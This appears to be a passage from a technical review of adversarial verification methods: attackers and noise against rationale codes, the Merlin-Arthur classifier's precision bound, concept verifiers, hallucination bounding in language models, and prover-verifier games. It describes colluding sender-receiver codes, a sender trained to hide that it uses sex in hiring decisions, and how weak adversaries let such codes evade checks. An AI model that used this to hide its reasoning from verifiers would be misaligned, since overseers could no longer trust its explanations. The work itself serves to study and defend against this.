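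Neither calculation guarantees that training will find the better strategy. If the sender has used only punctuation from the start, the receiver may never have learned what "lovely" means. In that case, the sender gains nothing by switching to "lovely" unless the receiver also changes.

The attacker can also help the receiver focus on the right topic. Suppose a reviewer likes a beer's look but complains about its taste, and the task is to judge the look. The attacker will probably select the complaint, and the receiver then learns from the instruction that remarks about taste are neutral for this task.

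### Measured effects of the attacker

To test whether ordinary pairs develop codes, Liu and colleagues trained an attacker alongside a sender and receiver on beer reviews, without the instruction. The attacker succeeded at a rate they call "remarkably high", which suggests that the receiver had learned patterns available in reviews of both classes. With the instruction, the rate fell to around 50%.

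That is the rate to expect from a receiver that gets no useful information from the attacker's words, because it has to choose between two labels and will be wrong half the time. It also suggests that the pairs did more than weaken their codes, because a receiver that was still 75% confident that a full stop meant a positive review would give the wrong label every time the attacker sent one from a negative review. The result covers only an attacker that learned together with the receiver. A stricter test would freeze the trained receiver and then optimize new senders against it.

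Liu and colleagues also measured how well the sender's selections matched human annotations. They added the attacker to the plain pair and to FR, the 2022 method in which the sender and receiver share the part of the network that reads the text. The table gives F1 scores for selections of about 10% of each review. The last two rows come from graph tasks, where the sender selects nodes instead of words.

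| Task | Plain pair | Plain pair with attacker | FR | FR with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: look | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Beer: aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Beer: palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Hotel: location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| Hotel: service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 |
| Graphs: BA2Motifs | 36.4 | 40.0 | 39.6 | 42.3 |
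| Graphs: GOODMotif | 43.2 | 44.6 | 44.3 | 46.1 |

The attacker also raised every score when the sender selected about 20% or 30% of each beer review. In total, it helped both methods in all 12 text settings. When Liu and colleagues replaced the small recurrent networks with the pretrained language model BERT, adding the attacker to FR raised its scores on the three beer tasks by 2.4 to 7.2 points.

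Each text result comes from a single training run, so the smallest gains, such as 0.2 points for hotel location, could easily be due to chance. The consistency of the gains across settings is better evidence than any one score. Liu and colleagues repeated the graph experiments five times, but the gains were 1.4 to 3.6 points, and each method's scores had standard deviations of 2.5 to 5.2 points.

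They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose language model, to classify the reviews and quote its evidence. It scored 60.2 for a beer's look, 59.8 for aroma and 50.4 for palate. The much smaller networks with an attacker scored almost as well on look and clearly better on aroma and palate. The comparison is rough because the language model chose how much text to quote.

### Noise instead of an adversary

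A simpler way to disrupt a code is to damage the messages. In *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023) randomly replace some of the selected words before the receiver sees them, but only during training. Words with low TF-IDF scores are more likely to be replaced. TF-IDF is a standard measure that is high for words that are frequent in one text but rare in others. Commas and words like "the" have low scores, so a code that relies on them becomes unreliable, while most of the distinctive words get through.

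The benefit was largest for powerful senders. On film reviews, Storek and colleagues compared a sender whose BERT weights stayed fixed during training with one that could adjust them. Without noise, the adjustable sender matched human annotations less well than the fixed one, with an F1 score of 27.6 against 30.0. With noise, it matched them better, at 33.3 against 30.5, and its receiver's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 87.9%. All figures are averages over five runs. The results fit the idea that a more capable sender is better at building a code and better at finding evidence once the code stops working.

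Noise also has drawbacks. It improved the rationales on FEVER, a dataset for checking factual claims, but lowered accuracy from 82.1% to 78.2%. The best amount of noise varied from task to task, and too much destroyed useful evidence. A sender trained with noise sometimes skipped common words that belonged to the evidence, such as "film" in "the film is cast perfectly".

The method also relies on a guess, made in advance, about which words a code will use. If the pair settles on rare words, such as the names of breweries, TF-IDF will score them as important and the noise will mostly leave them unchanged. An attacker doesn't need this guess, because it searches for whatever the receiver responds to. But noise needs no third network and is easy to add to an existing system.

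Liu and colleagues also tested noise injection, which scored higher than the plain pair with an attacker in 3 of the 12 text settings and never higher than FR with an attacker. Their comparison probably understates the benefit of noise, because it used small recurrent networks, and Storek and colleagues found that noise helped most when the sender was powerful.

### Codes that look like evidence

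Liu and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues' warning that degeneration is harder to rule out than earlier methods assumed. In Zheng and colleagues' simplest code, the sender adds the first word of a positive review or the first two words of a negative one. This code would not work against a competing adversary, which can just as easily select the first two words of a positive review and leave out the real evidence that the sender included to disguise the code.

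Another of their examples is much harder to catch. A hidden classifier reads the whole review and predicts a label. If the label is "negative", the sender selects the three most negative words in the review, and if it is "positive", the three most positive. A single network could learn to imitate both steps, and its rationales would look reasonable. But the hidden classifier may have based its label on something other than these words, such as the name of the brewery, and the rationale would not show this.

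An attacker can mislead this receiver only if positive reviews also contain three strongly negative words. If they rarely do, the attack fails, as it should, because the selected words are evidence for the label. But those words don't explain how the sender reached its decision. Zheng and colleagues argue that a rationale can't count as an explanation unless people also understand how the sender selects it.

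Their experiments suggest that people often don't. They trained two kinds of rationale model on sentences from film reviews and replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". Even when the predicted label stayed the same, the selected words changed in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for the other. In the less stable model, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning then studied ten of a model's decisions and tried to match selections to sentences before and after a replacement. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, about as many as by guessing. Neither model had trained with an adversary, so the results don't show how Chang's and Liu's methods would have done. But while both methods reward a sender for selecting words that the adversary can't copy, neither rewards it for selecting words in a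 way that people can follow.

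## What the Merlin-Arthur classifier guarantees about its messages

The guarantees for the 2019 methods apply only to networks that play their roles perfectly, which real networks don't. Wäldchen and colleagues, whose example of four film reviews defeats the complement predictor, wanted a guarantee that also covers imperfect networks. Their Merlin-Arthur classifier is a game with a competing adversary, and they use two measurable error rates to prove a minimum for how informative its messages are. This is the most precise answer so far to when an adversary forces informative messages. But the minimum also depends on two quantities that researchers usually can't measure, so the strength of the guarantee depends on assumptions about them.

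The name "Merlin-Arthur" comes from a kind of interactive proof in complexity theory. Arthur, the receiver, sees a small part of an input, such as a few pixels of a photograph, and either names a class or answers "Don't know". Merlin, the helpful sender, selects pixels that should lead Arthur to the right class. Morgana, the adversary, selects pixels from the same photograph to make Arthur name a wrong class. Wäldchen and colleagues call each selection a feature.

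Answering "Don't know" lowers completeness if Merlin sent the feature, but it doesn't lower soundness if Morgana did. If Arthur always answered "Don't know", soundness would be perfect and completeness would be zero, so neither number is very informative without the other.

### Boats, islands, sea and sky

Suppose the inputs are equal numbers of boat and island photographs, and every photograph shows some sea and some sky. Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur can settle on a private convention in which Merlin sends a patch of sea from every boat photograph and a patch of sky from every island photograph. Arthur is then always right, although sea and sky are equally common in both classes. Adding Morgana breaks the code in four steps:

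1. Morgana sends a patch of sky from a boat photograph, and Arthur answers "island". A patch of sea from an island photograph works just as well.
2. Arthur's loss rises, and it learns to answer "Don't know" to both kinds of patch.
3. Arthur can't tell who sent a patch, so it now answers "Don't know" to Merlin's sea and sky as well.
4. Merlin has to find patches that Morgana can't use, such as part of a boat's hull, which no island photograph contains.

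The third step depends on Arthur not knowing who sent the patch. If the patches identified the sender, Arthur could ignore Morgana and keep using the code with Merlin. The fourth step works only because senders must select features that are present in the photograph. If Morgana could add a hull to a photograph of an island, Arthur would have to distrust hulls too, and Merlin would have no convincing feature left to send.

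Arthur's training loss determines how strongly it reacts. It minimizes

L = (1 − γ) · L_Merlin + γ · L_Morgana,

where L_Merlin is −log P(right class), L_Morgana is −log[P(right class) + P("Don't know")], and γ is the weight on resisting Morgana. Suppose Merlin sends sea from every boat photograph and Morgana sends it from every island photograph. Arthur's loss is then lowest if it gives "boat" a probability of 1 − γ whenever it sees sea. With γ = 0.67, that is about a third, and Arthur can put the rest on "Don't know". If γ were 0.3, Arthur would still answer "boat" with 70% confidence, and the code would survive. Wäldchen and colleagues set γ above 0.5 when they want good soundness.

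### A guarantee for most of the data

To say how informative a feature is, Wäldchen and colleagues use its precision, which is the probability that a random input containing the feature has the same class as the input it came from. Merlin's average precision is

Pr(M) = E_y[P_x(c(x) = c(y) | x contains M(y))],

where M(y) is the feature Merlin selects from input y, c is the true class, and x is a second random input. A patch of sea has a precision of 0.5, and a hull that appears only in boat photographs has a precision of 1. Because x is a random input, precision doesn't depend on the sender's habits, so it measures whether a message is grounded.

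Precision is hard to measure directly on complex data, because a patch large enough to identify a boat probably appears in only one photograph. Some explanation methods estimate what else a photograph with that patch might contain by filling in the rest, but both common ways of doing this can mislead. If a program cuts a cat-shaped piece out of a plain black picture and surrounds it with random noise, a classifier labels the result a cat. If a generative model fills in the surroundings of a ship, it will probably add water, because ships in its training data are always on water. A classifier that detects only water would then seem to detect the ship.

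Wäldchen and colleagues avoid this problem by deriving precision from Arthur's errors. Their first theorem fixes Merlin's strategy and assumes that Arthur and Morgana play perfectly. Let ε be the share of inputs on which Merlin fails to get the right answer or Morgana gets a wrong one. Then there is a subset containing at least 1 − ε of the data on which every one of Merlin's features has a precision of 1.

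The proof starts by removing every input on which Merlin fails or Morgana succeeds. Suppose two of the remaining inputs, a boat and an island, both contain the feature that Merlin sends from the boat. Arthur answers "boat" when it sees this feature, because Merlin succeeds on the boat. Morgana could therefore fool Arthur by sending the same feature from the island. But then the island would already have been removed, which is a contradiction.

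Unlike Chang and colleagues' theorem, the proof doesn't require features to be independent of one another, but it does require a perfect Morgana. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that an exhaustive search can provide one for small tables of data. If a table has 14 columns and each feature consists of exactly seven of them, there are only 3,432 selections to try for each row.

### Many fish in one picture

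It would be simpler to say that precision on the full dataset is at least 1 − ε, but that is false. Wäldchen and colleagues show why with 14 pictures of six different fish and six different fruits:

| Class | Six pictures | One picture |
|---|---|---|
| A | One fish each, all different | All six fruits |
| B | One fruit each, all different | All six fish |

Merlin sends a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, and Arthur answers "A" when he receives a fish and "B" when he receives a fruit. This works for 12 of the 14 pictures. It fails for the picture with all the fruits, which belongs to class A but has no fish for Merlin to send. Morgana can send one of its fruits, and Arthur will wrongly answer "B". The picture with all the fish fails in the same way, with the classes reversed. Completeness and soundness are both 6/7, or about 86%, so ε is 1/7.

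Yet the features are useless as evidence, because each fish appears in exactly two pictures, one from each class, so its precision is 0.5. The same is true of each fruit. The first theorem still holds because it covers only the 12 pictures left after removing the two crowded ones, and in those pictures a fish does identify class A.

The code survives because the fish are spread over six pictures in one class but all appear in a single picture in the other, so Merlin can use them on six pictures and Morgana on only one. Wäldchen and colleagues call this asymmetric feature correlation and measure it with a number κ (kappa). For the fish, κ compares how often a given fish appears in each class, counting only pictures that contain at least one fish. Each fish appears in the only such picture in class B but in just one of the six in class A, so κ = 6. In general, κ is the largest such ratio over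 both classes and all possible sets of features, averaged over the inputs in which Merlin might use them.

Increasing the example to 99 fish and 99 fruits raises completeness and soundness to 99%, but every feature still has a precision of only 0.5. So if κ is large enough, the classifier can score highly against an adversary even when the messages are completely uninformative.

The complement predictor has the same problem. When the sender selects the only fish in a picture, nothing is left for that adversary to read, and it can recover the class only from the two crowded pictures. (Wäldchen and colleagues also construct a counterexample for debate, where Arthur sees both senders' features at once.)

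### The bound for imperfect players

The second theorem covers the whole dataset and allows all three players to make mistakes:

Pr(M) ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α) · ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α) · ε_s / B)

- **ε_c** is the completeness error, or how often Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's feature, measured on whichever class is worse.
- **ε_s** is the soundness error, or how often Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class, again on the worse class.
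- **B** is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller one, so it is 1 for balanced data.
- **κ** is the asymmetric feature correlation.
- **α** (alpha) is Morgana's relative success rate.

The last of these, α, compares the two senders. For each class, the relevant inputs are those containing a feature that Merlin uses to convince Arthur. We divide Morgana's success rate on such inputs from the wrong class by Merlin's success rate on those from the right class, and α is the lowest ratio across the classes. Morgana can therefore miss many attacks without weakening the guarantee, as long as it finds Merlin's features about as often as Merlin does.

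The proof first treats Merlin's successful features for a class as a group. At least 1 − ε_c of the inputs in that class must contain one of them. Few inputs in the other class can contain one, because Morgana could use the features there, and the measured ε_s divided by α limits how many such inputs Morgana may have missed. The group is therefore good evidence for the class. Finally, κ limits how much weaker a single feature can be as evidence than the group. In the fish example, "some fish" is correct evidence for class A in six pictures out of seven, although each individual fish is correct evidence only half the time.

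For the fish and fruits, ε_c = ε_s = 1/7, κ = 6, and α and B are both 1. The bound is

1 − 1/7 − (6/7) / (6/7 + 6/7) = 5/14 ≈ 0.36,

which is below the true precision of 0.5, as it should be. If someone had assumed that κ was 1, the formula would have given 5/7, or about 0.71. That would have been a false guarantee.

Precision also gives a minimum for mutual information, which is how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the class. With balanced classes, the minimum is 1 bit minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability Pr(M). The table shows how much the unmeasured ratio κ/α matters when completeness and soundness are both 95%.

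| κ/α | Guaranteed precision | Guaranteed information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.40 bits |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.13 bits |
| 20 | 0.44 | None |

These are averages, so individual features may be worse. Wäldchen and colleagues show that if the average precision is 0.95, at least half of the features Merlin sends have a precision of 0.9 or more. The bound doesn't require training to reach an equilibrium, so developers can save the networks at any point, measure the two error rates, and apply the formula to that version.

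### Hiding a sensitive feature

Wäldchen and colleagues first tested the classifier on US census data. The task imitates an employer that wants to hire only men without showing that it selects by sex. Arthur had to accept men and reject women, and Merlin could send only one entry from each person's record. To make Merlin hide the real reason, the researchers added a penalty to its loss for sending the entry "sex". They also removed "relationship" and "marital status", which are strongly correlated with sex.

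When soundness didn't count (γ = 0) and there was no penalty, Merlin sent "sex". With a penalty of 3.5, it sent "education" for men and "hours per week" for women. The person's actual education hardly mattered, because Arthur could infer the person's sex from which entry Merlin sent. Morgana could exploit this by sending "hours per week" for a man and "education" for a woman.

The experimenters then set γ to 0.67 and required a soundness of at least 90%. With the same penalty of 3.5, Merlin went back to sending "sex". With a penalty of 10, it hid "sex" again, but it could no longer discriminate while doing so. Completeness fell to 0.45, which is slightly worse than tossing a coin because the data contained equal numbers of men and women.

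Ordinary explanation methods failed a similar test. Wäldchen and colleagues tested six popular methods that score how much each entry influenced a decision. For each method, they trained a standard classifier on the same task with an extra incentive to make "sex" look unimportant. Every classifier predicted sex with more than 98% accuracy, compared with at most 75% for one without access to that entry, but none of the six methods strongly highlighted "sex".

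With the removed columns put back, Merlin now reached a completeness of 71% even with the heavy penalty and high soundness, mostly by sending "relationship". The theorem allows this because a person's relationship entry is evidence of their sex. The adversary stops Merlin from creating a correlation through its choice of features, but it can't remove one that is already in the data. In this experiment, an auditor would at least see that the decisions are based on "relationship" and could ask whether that is acceptable.

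### Checking the bound on handwritten digits

The second set of experiments used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. These images are simple enough that the same small group of pixels appears in several of them, so Wäldchen and colleagues could estimate precision directly and compare it with the bound. For example, one feature that Merlin selected from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s.

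The experimenters first confirmed that a pair without an adversary develops a code. They trained Merlin and Arthur to distinguish the digits 1 to 5, then calculated how much of Arthur's information about the digit must have come from Merlin's choice of pixels rather than the pixels themselves. In the sea-and-sky code, for example, this would be the full 1 bit. Without Morgana, Arthur's error rate stayed low even when the features were uninformative. With Morgana and a soundness above 95%, the information from Merlin's choice fell to zero even for very small features, and Arthur made more errors on those features, so some of the pair's accuracy without Morgana had come from the code.

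For the main comparison, Arthur had to tell 2s from 4s or 6s from 9s. Wäldchen and colleagues tried several versions of the two senders. In some, each sender was a neural network, while in others it was an optimizer that searched each image separately for the best pixels. An optimizing Morgana gives a stricter test because it searches for the trained Arthur's weaknesses on the test images. It also avoids a problem with training a Morgana network, which tends to drift away from good strategies when Arthur is hard to fool and then needs time to recover if he becomes vulnerable again.

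Assuming κ and α to be small constants, the bound stayed below the estimated precision in every setup. The two were close when Merlin could send many pixels, but the bound fell sharply when Merlin could send only a few. One reason is that the bound depends on the worse class, and Arthur often gave up on one of the two digits when features were small. The bound was also too pessimistic when Merlin was a network and Morgana an optimizer, because Merlin had to rely on its training while Morgana could run a new search on each test image.

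Wäldchen and colleagues regard the results as evidence for their assumption about κ and α, and say that the assumption needs testing on more datasets. The evidence is indirect, because a large κ would lead to false guarantees only if the networks also found and used a code that exploits it. The experiment shows that this didn't happen with a few pairs of digits, but it doesn't show how large κ was.

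### Two unknown quantities

In general, κ is at most the number of different features a single input can contain, but this limit is rarely useful. If features are patches of a fixed size and shape, an MNIST image with 28 × 28 pixels contains at most 784 of them. To guarantee a precision of 0.9 with κ = 784, α = 1 and a completeness of 95%, Morgana could succeed on at most about one image in 15,700. If any group of pixels can be a feature, the limit grows exponentially with the size of the image.

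Wäldchen and colleagues give two reasons to expect less trouble in practice. A code has to work on new images as well as the training images, which rules out many intricate patterns of pixels. They also conjecture that when κ is hard to calculate, a code that exploits it is hard to find. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) formulates this as an optimization problem, in which a colluding Merlin and Arthur look for the least informative features that still achieve a given completeness and soundness. Even if the problem is hard in general, some cases may be easy, such as the fish-and-fruit data, where the code is to send a fish for one class and a fruit for the other.

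A weak Morgana is just as dangerous. Wäldchen and colleagues describe a class of images in which all but a few pixels are blank and the values of those few add up to a fixed total, say 1,000. For each of these images, the other class has an image with no blank pixels that contains the same few values among many others. Merlin sends the non-blank pixels from an image in the first class, and Arthur checks that they add up to 1,000. For an image in the second class, Merlin sends one more pixel than that, and Arthur just counts them.

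Arthur is always right, even though pixels that add up to 1,000 are no evidence for the first class, since both images in each pair contain them. To exploit this, Morgana would have to find the right pixels in a full image. This is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Merlin can find them easily because all the other pixels in its images are blank. So measured soundness would look excellent even though α was close to zero.

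Wäldchen and colleagues think such extreme cases are unlikely in most real data and recommend giving Morgana at least as much computing power as Merlin. The same concern applies to one of the uses they propose, in which an outside auditor uses its own Morgana to test a company's hiring classifier. If the company's Merlin is much better than the auditor's Morgana, the soundness score may be high only because the auditor's search missed the code.

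Even if κ and α were known, the guarantee would apply only to the data. Water predicts boats in one well-known image collection, so a patch of water could have high precision there and still be of little use for classifying photographs taken elsewhere. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that when a feature looks informative in the test data, it either is informative or shows where the data are biased. This helps people find the bias, but someone still has to notice that the feature is strange.

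### Concepts instead of pixels

The Merlin-Arthur classifier was hard to extend to larger images, because they have far more pixels to choose from and people can learn little from a scattered selection. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by having the senders choose from a list of concepts. A separate network, fixed during training, first turns each image into scores for words or object properties. For photographs, the list comes from image captions. Merlin and Morgana each select 32 concepts, and Arthur sees only the scores for the selected concepts.

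The table compares this system with a pixel version of the same game. The last column gives the accuracy of an ordinary nonlinear classifier that takes concept scores as input, without any senders. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet contain photographs in 100 and 1,000 classes, respectively. COCOLogic combines photographs with logical rules, and the two CLEVR-Hans sets contain computer-generated scenes of simple objects.

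| Dataset | Pixels: completeness / soundness (%) | Concepts: completeness / soundness (%) | No senders: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.3 / 96.3 | 83.3 / 100.0 | 79.3 |
| ImageNet | 35.1 / 99.7 | 67.0 / 99.9 | 69.0 |
| COCOLogic | 42.6 / 97.7 | 75.4 / 97.9 | 70.1 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 96.6 / 100.0 | 98.9 / 100.0 | 98.1 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 97.6 / 99.9 | 97.9 / 100.0 | 97.8 |

Using concepts instead of pixels made the game workable on photographs, with lower accuracy than the ordinary classifier only on ImageNet. Soundness was almost always high, even for the pixel version that classified just 15% of CIFAR-100 images correctly. The gain in completeness means more, because an Arthur that rarely gives an answer is hard to fool. The soundness results also cover only a Morgana network that trained alongside Arthur.

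Turan and colleagues write that κ and α can't in general be estimated from data, and they treat the theory as motivation for the method, not as a measured guarantee. Estimating precision directly would also fail for the photographs, because their concept scores are continuous and two images almost never have exactly the same scores. Using concepts also makes the messages depend on the network that produces the scores. Merlin can't make up a score, but if that network wrongly detects a boat, Arthur can't check the photograph.

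Another experiment shows how the adversary deals with correlations already in the data. In one version of CLEVR-Hans, an irrelevant property, such as the colour of a cube, predicts the class during training but not in the final test. When every training image contained this shortcut, the game helped little. The Merlin-Arthur classifier's test accuracy was 94.2% on CLEVR-Hans3, compared with 95.0% for the ordinary classifier, and 92.2% against 90.7% on CLEVR-Hans7. When 1% of the images lacked the shortcut, it did better on both, with 97.1% against 94.8% and 94.7% against 92.7%. One explanation is that Morgana can only expose a misleading feature if some images of the other class contain it.

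### Language models that answer from documents

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) adapts the game to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Such models often answer even when the document doesn't contain the answer. Arthur is the language model, which receives a question and a passage. Merlin and Morgana each hide 60% of the passage. Merlin tries to keep the text that supports the correct answer, while Morgana tries to provoke a wrong one. Arthur should answer correctly from Merlin's version, and either answer correctly or reply "Reject" when it sees Morgana's.

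A program, rather than a trained network, plays both senders. It hides one word or sentence at a time, records how Arthur's answer probabilities change, and uses the results to decide what Merlin and Morgana should hide. In normal use, Arthur reads the original passage without Merlin. The experiment is therefore less informative about collusion between two trained models than about whether an adversary can teach a receiver to rely on evidence.

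Deiseroth and colleagues gave three small models 200 steps of Merlin-Arthur training and compared them with versions trained in the ordinary way on the same questions. The table shows soundness with ordinary training to the left of each arrow and with Merlin-Arthur training to the right. It counts only questions that the model could answer from the full passage.

| Question set | Llama 1B (%) | Llama 3B (%) | Qwen 4B (%) |
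|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 84 → 96 | 78 → 97 | 84 → 98 |
| HotpotQA | 26 → 90 | 28 → 92 | 24 → 92 |
| TriviaQA | 91 → 91 | 95 → 93 | 92 → 85 |

The improvement on HotpotQA is large because every question in that set has an answer, so ordinary training never rewards a model for declining to answer. On TriviaQA, soundness stayed the same or fell. Accuracy on full passages changed by at most three percentage points.

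Completeness on HotpotQA was higher after ordinary training (98% to 99%) than after Merlin-Arthur training (90% to 94%), but Merlin's passages contained the evidence for the answer less often after ordinary training. Deiseroth and colleagues conclude that Merlin was exploiting irrelevant cues that the ordinary model responded to. So even a simple search can find messages that lead a model to the correct answer without containing evidence for it, and training against Morgana makes such messages less effective.

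This version of soundness also accepts correct answers to Morgana's passages, so a model that remembers the answer from its earlier training can score well without being given any evidence. *Bounding Hallucinations*, Parcalabescu's later article on the same project for the company Aleph Alpha, uses a stricter definition under which the model has to decline to answer.

Deiseroth and colleagues also use the two error rates to calculate the minimum information that the answer must share with the passage. They get 0.28 bits when completeness and soundness are both 90%, assuming that κ and α are both about 1. They argue that strongly uneven features are unlikely in question answering and that Morgana is at least as powerful as Merlin, but they measure neither κ nor α. If κ/α were 6, as in the fish-and-fruit example, the same error rates would guarantee nothing.

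The theorem implies that a weak Morgana makes the reported number too optimistic, although Parcalabescu writes that it makes the number "only pessimistic". Suppose completeness is 90% and a perfect Morgana could fool Arthur 20% of the time, but the actual Morgana finds only half of these attacks. The measured soundness error is then 10%, and the formula with α = 1 gives 0.28 bits, although the correct minimum is 0.14. A weak Merlin, by contrast, makes the estimate pessimistic because it lowers the measured completeness. Parcalabescu reports that the program's selections agreed closely with an exhaustive search, which supports the assumption about α better than the argument that Morgana is as powerful as Merlin.

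The same article describes a test on German planning law, in which models had to decide whether a pipeline project's case file showed that it met certain legal conditions. In 22 of the 100 cases, the file didn't settle the question. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with a reinforcement-learning version of the game declined to give a verdict in 20 of those 22, compared with 11 for the same model without the game. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 declined in 16 and its successor, Opus 5, in 6. All the models had instructions to decline when the evidence was insufficient. The Merlin-Arthur model had trained on very different material, so what it learned seems to carry over to new documents. But the test was small, and each model answered each question only once.

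## Prover-verifier games in small networks

The Merlin-Arthur classifier uses one sender to help the receiver and another to mislead it. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a single network for both roles. This sender, called the prover, always argues for the answer "yes", so it helps the receiver when "yes" is right and acts as its adversary when "no" is right. The receiver, called the verifier, is rewarded only for right answers.

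The game with composite numbers is of this kind if the sender always claims that the number is composite. The sender can prove this for 91, but for 97, which is prime, it succeeds only if the receiver skips the check.

Unlike the receivers in selective rationalization, the receiver in a prover-verifier game also has access to the input. It has to be too weak to find the answer alone, or it could ignore the messages. In their toy tasks, Anil and colleagues weaken the receiver by restricting its network, but they argue that this is unnecessary for hard problems. Many search problems, such as subset sum, are much harder to solve than to check.

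The two networks minimize

L_v = E[−log p(y | x, z)] for the receiver,

L_p = E[−log p(y′ | x, z)] for the sender,

where x is the input, z the message, y the right answer, and p the probability that the receiver gives to an answer. The sender defends the answer y′, which is always "yes". On true inputs, meaning those where "yes" is right, the two losses are identical, just as in cooperative training. On false inputs they pull in opposite directions. If the receiver gives "yes" a probability of 20% there, its own loss is 0.32 bits and the sender's is 2.32 bits.

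The prover's loss, L_p, does not reward it for telling the truth, so any honesty has to come from the verifier's checks. Anil and colleagues want a protocol with perfect completeness and soundness.

### Who commits first

Whether the game leads to such a protocol depends on the order of play. Each network commits to a strategy, in practice by fixing its weights. At some point the networks also learn the instance, meaning a particular input and its right answer. Anil and colleagues consider all eight possible orders. They look for a Nash equilibrium if both networks commit at once, and otherwise for a Stackelberg equilibrium led by whichever network commits first.

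| Order | Is a perfect protocol always an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a perfect protocol? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver, sender, instance | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Receiver, instance, sender | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both at once, instance | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Sender, receiver, instance | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Sender, instance, receiver | No | No | Trivial verifier |
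| Instance, both at once | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, receiver, sender | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, sender, receiver | No | No | Trivial verifier |

The "trivial verifier" appears whenever the receiver gets the instance before it commits to a rule. If the number is 91 and the receiver already has the label "composite", it can adopt the rule "always accept". For 97, which is prime, it can adopt "always decline". Its loss is zero in both cases, but it hasn't learned to check divisors.

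A sender that commits first can do better by giving the receiver no information, a problem called "flood-the-zone". Suppose half the numbers are composite and the receiver can't tell which without help. If the sender commits to sending a divisor whenever there is one, the receiver will learn to accept numbers that come with a divisor and decline the rest. If the receiver is 95% sure each time, the sender's loss is 0.07 bits on composite numbers and 4.32 bits on primes, or about 2.2 bits on average. If the sender instead commits to sending a 1 with every number, the receiver can only give each number a 50% chance of being composite, and the sender's loss is 1 bit.

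This happens because a well-calibrated receiver's average confidence in "yes" has to match the share of true inputs, here 50%. The sender can't raise that average. It can only make the confidence higher for some inputs and lower for others, and the logarithm falls more for the lower values than it rises for the higher ones. Anil and colleagues took the name from a media strategy of spreading so much disinformation that people no longer know what is true.

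The coordination problem arises when both networks commit to their strategies at the same time. As in the animal game, a sender that always sends the same message and a receiver that ignores it are in a Nash equilibrium. If the sender sends a 1 with every number, the receiver gains nothing by checking divisors. As long as the receiver ignores the messages, the sender gains nothing by sending real divisors. Both networks would do better on composite numbers if they changed strategy together.

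### Why the receiver should go first

In both orders that work, the receiver commits before the sender does and before the instance is revealed. The two orders differ only in whether the sender must also fix a general rule in advance or can choose its message for the specific instance.

The proof assumes that the receiver can use some flawless rule, v*. With the right sender, v* gives the right answer on every input, and no sender can make it output "yes" when the right answer is "no". The receiver may also choose at random among several rules.

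A perfect protocol is then an equilibrium. The receiver can't improve because its loss under v* is already zero. The sender can't improve either, because it already gets a "yes" on every true input and cannot get one on a false input.

For the converse, suppose the receiver gives some weight to a flawed rule. If the rule is incomplete, there is a true input on which no message produces a "yes". If the rule is unsound, some message produces a "yes" on a false input, and a sender that moves second will use it. In both cases the receiver's loss is above zero. The receiver could reduce its loss to zero by committing to v*, because the sender would respond with correct proofs. The flawed strategy is therefore not an equilibrium.

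The last step fails when both networks commit at once, because switching to v* gains the receiver nothing if the sender keeps sending 1s. If the receiver commits first, the sender will adapt to it.

In practice, calculating how the sender would respond to every change in the receiver takes a lot of compute, so Anil and colleagues update the two networks in turn, which is a search for a Nash equilibrium. They show that every verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so this search can find a good equilibrium. But it can also end in a bad one, and they need a separate test to tell which kind they have found.

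Work on language models still has the receiver go first. In *Prover-verifier games improve* (2024), each round trains the receiver and then a sender prompted to be either helpful or sneaky. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proves a similar theorem for a game in which a separate solver supplies the answer, which may be wrong.

### A channel with blank messages

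To find out whether ordinary training can reach the good equilibrium, Anil and colleagues analyse a very small game called the binary erasure channel. The name comes from information theory, where a binary erasure channel either delivers a bit intact or loses it. The input is 0 or 1, and the receiver must identify it from the sender's message alone. The sender always tries to get the receiver to answer 1. It can send the token "1" only when the input is 1 and the token "0" only when the input is 0, so these two tokens are verifiable messages. It can also send one of several blank tokens with either input.

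In the good equilibrium, the sender sends "1" whenever the input is 1, and the receiver answers 1 only when it gets that token. When the input is 0, it makes no difference whether the sender sends "0" or a blank.

Suppose the sender starts by sending the informative token half the time and a blank the other half, whatever the input. A blank is then equally likely to come from either input, so the receiver responds to it by answering 1 with a probability of 50%. On input 1, the token "1" leads the receiver to answer 1 nearly 100% of the time, so the sender uses that token more often. On input 0, the token "0" almost never leads to that answer and a blank does 50% of the time, so the sender shifts to blanks. Once it sends "1" for 90% of the 1s and a blank for 90% of the 0s, only one blank in ten comes from a 1. The receiver now takes a blank as a sign that the input is 0, which gives the sender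 even more reason to send "1" when it can.

Anil and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches this equilibrium if the sender initially has some chance of sending every allowed token. In the proof, the receiver learns much faster than the sender, and label smoothing stops the receiver from becoming completely certain of its answers. Without smoothing, the sender's average loss under L_p would be infinite against a receiver that is 100% sure on false inputs, however helpful the sender is on true ones.

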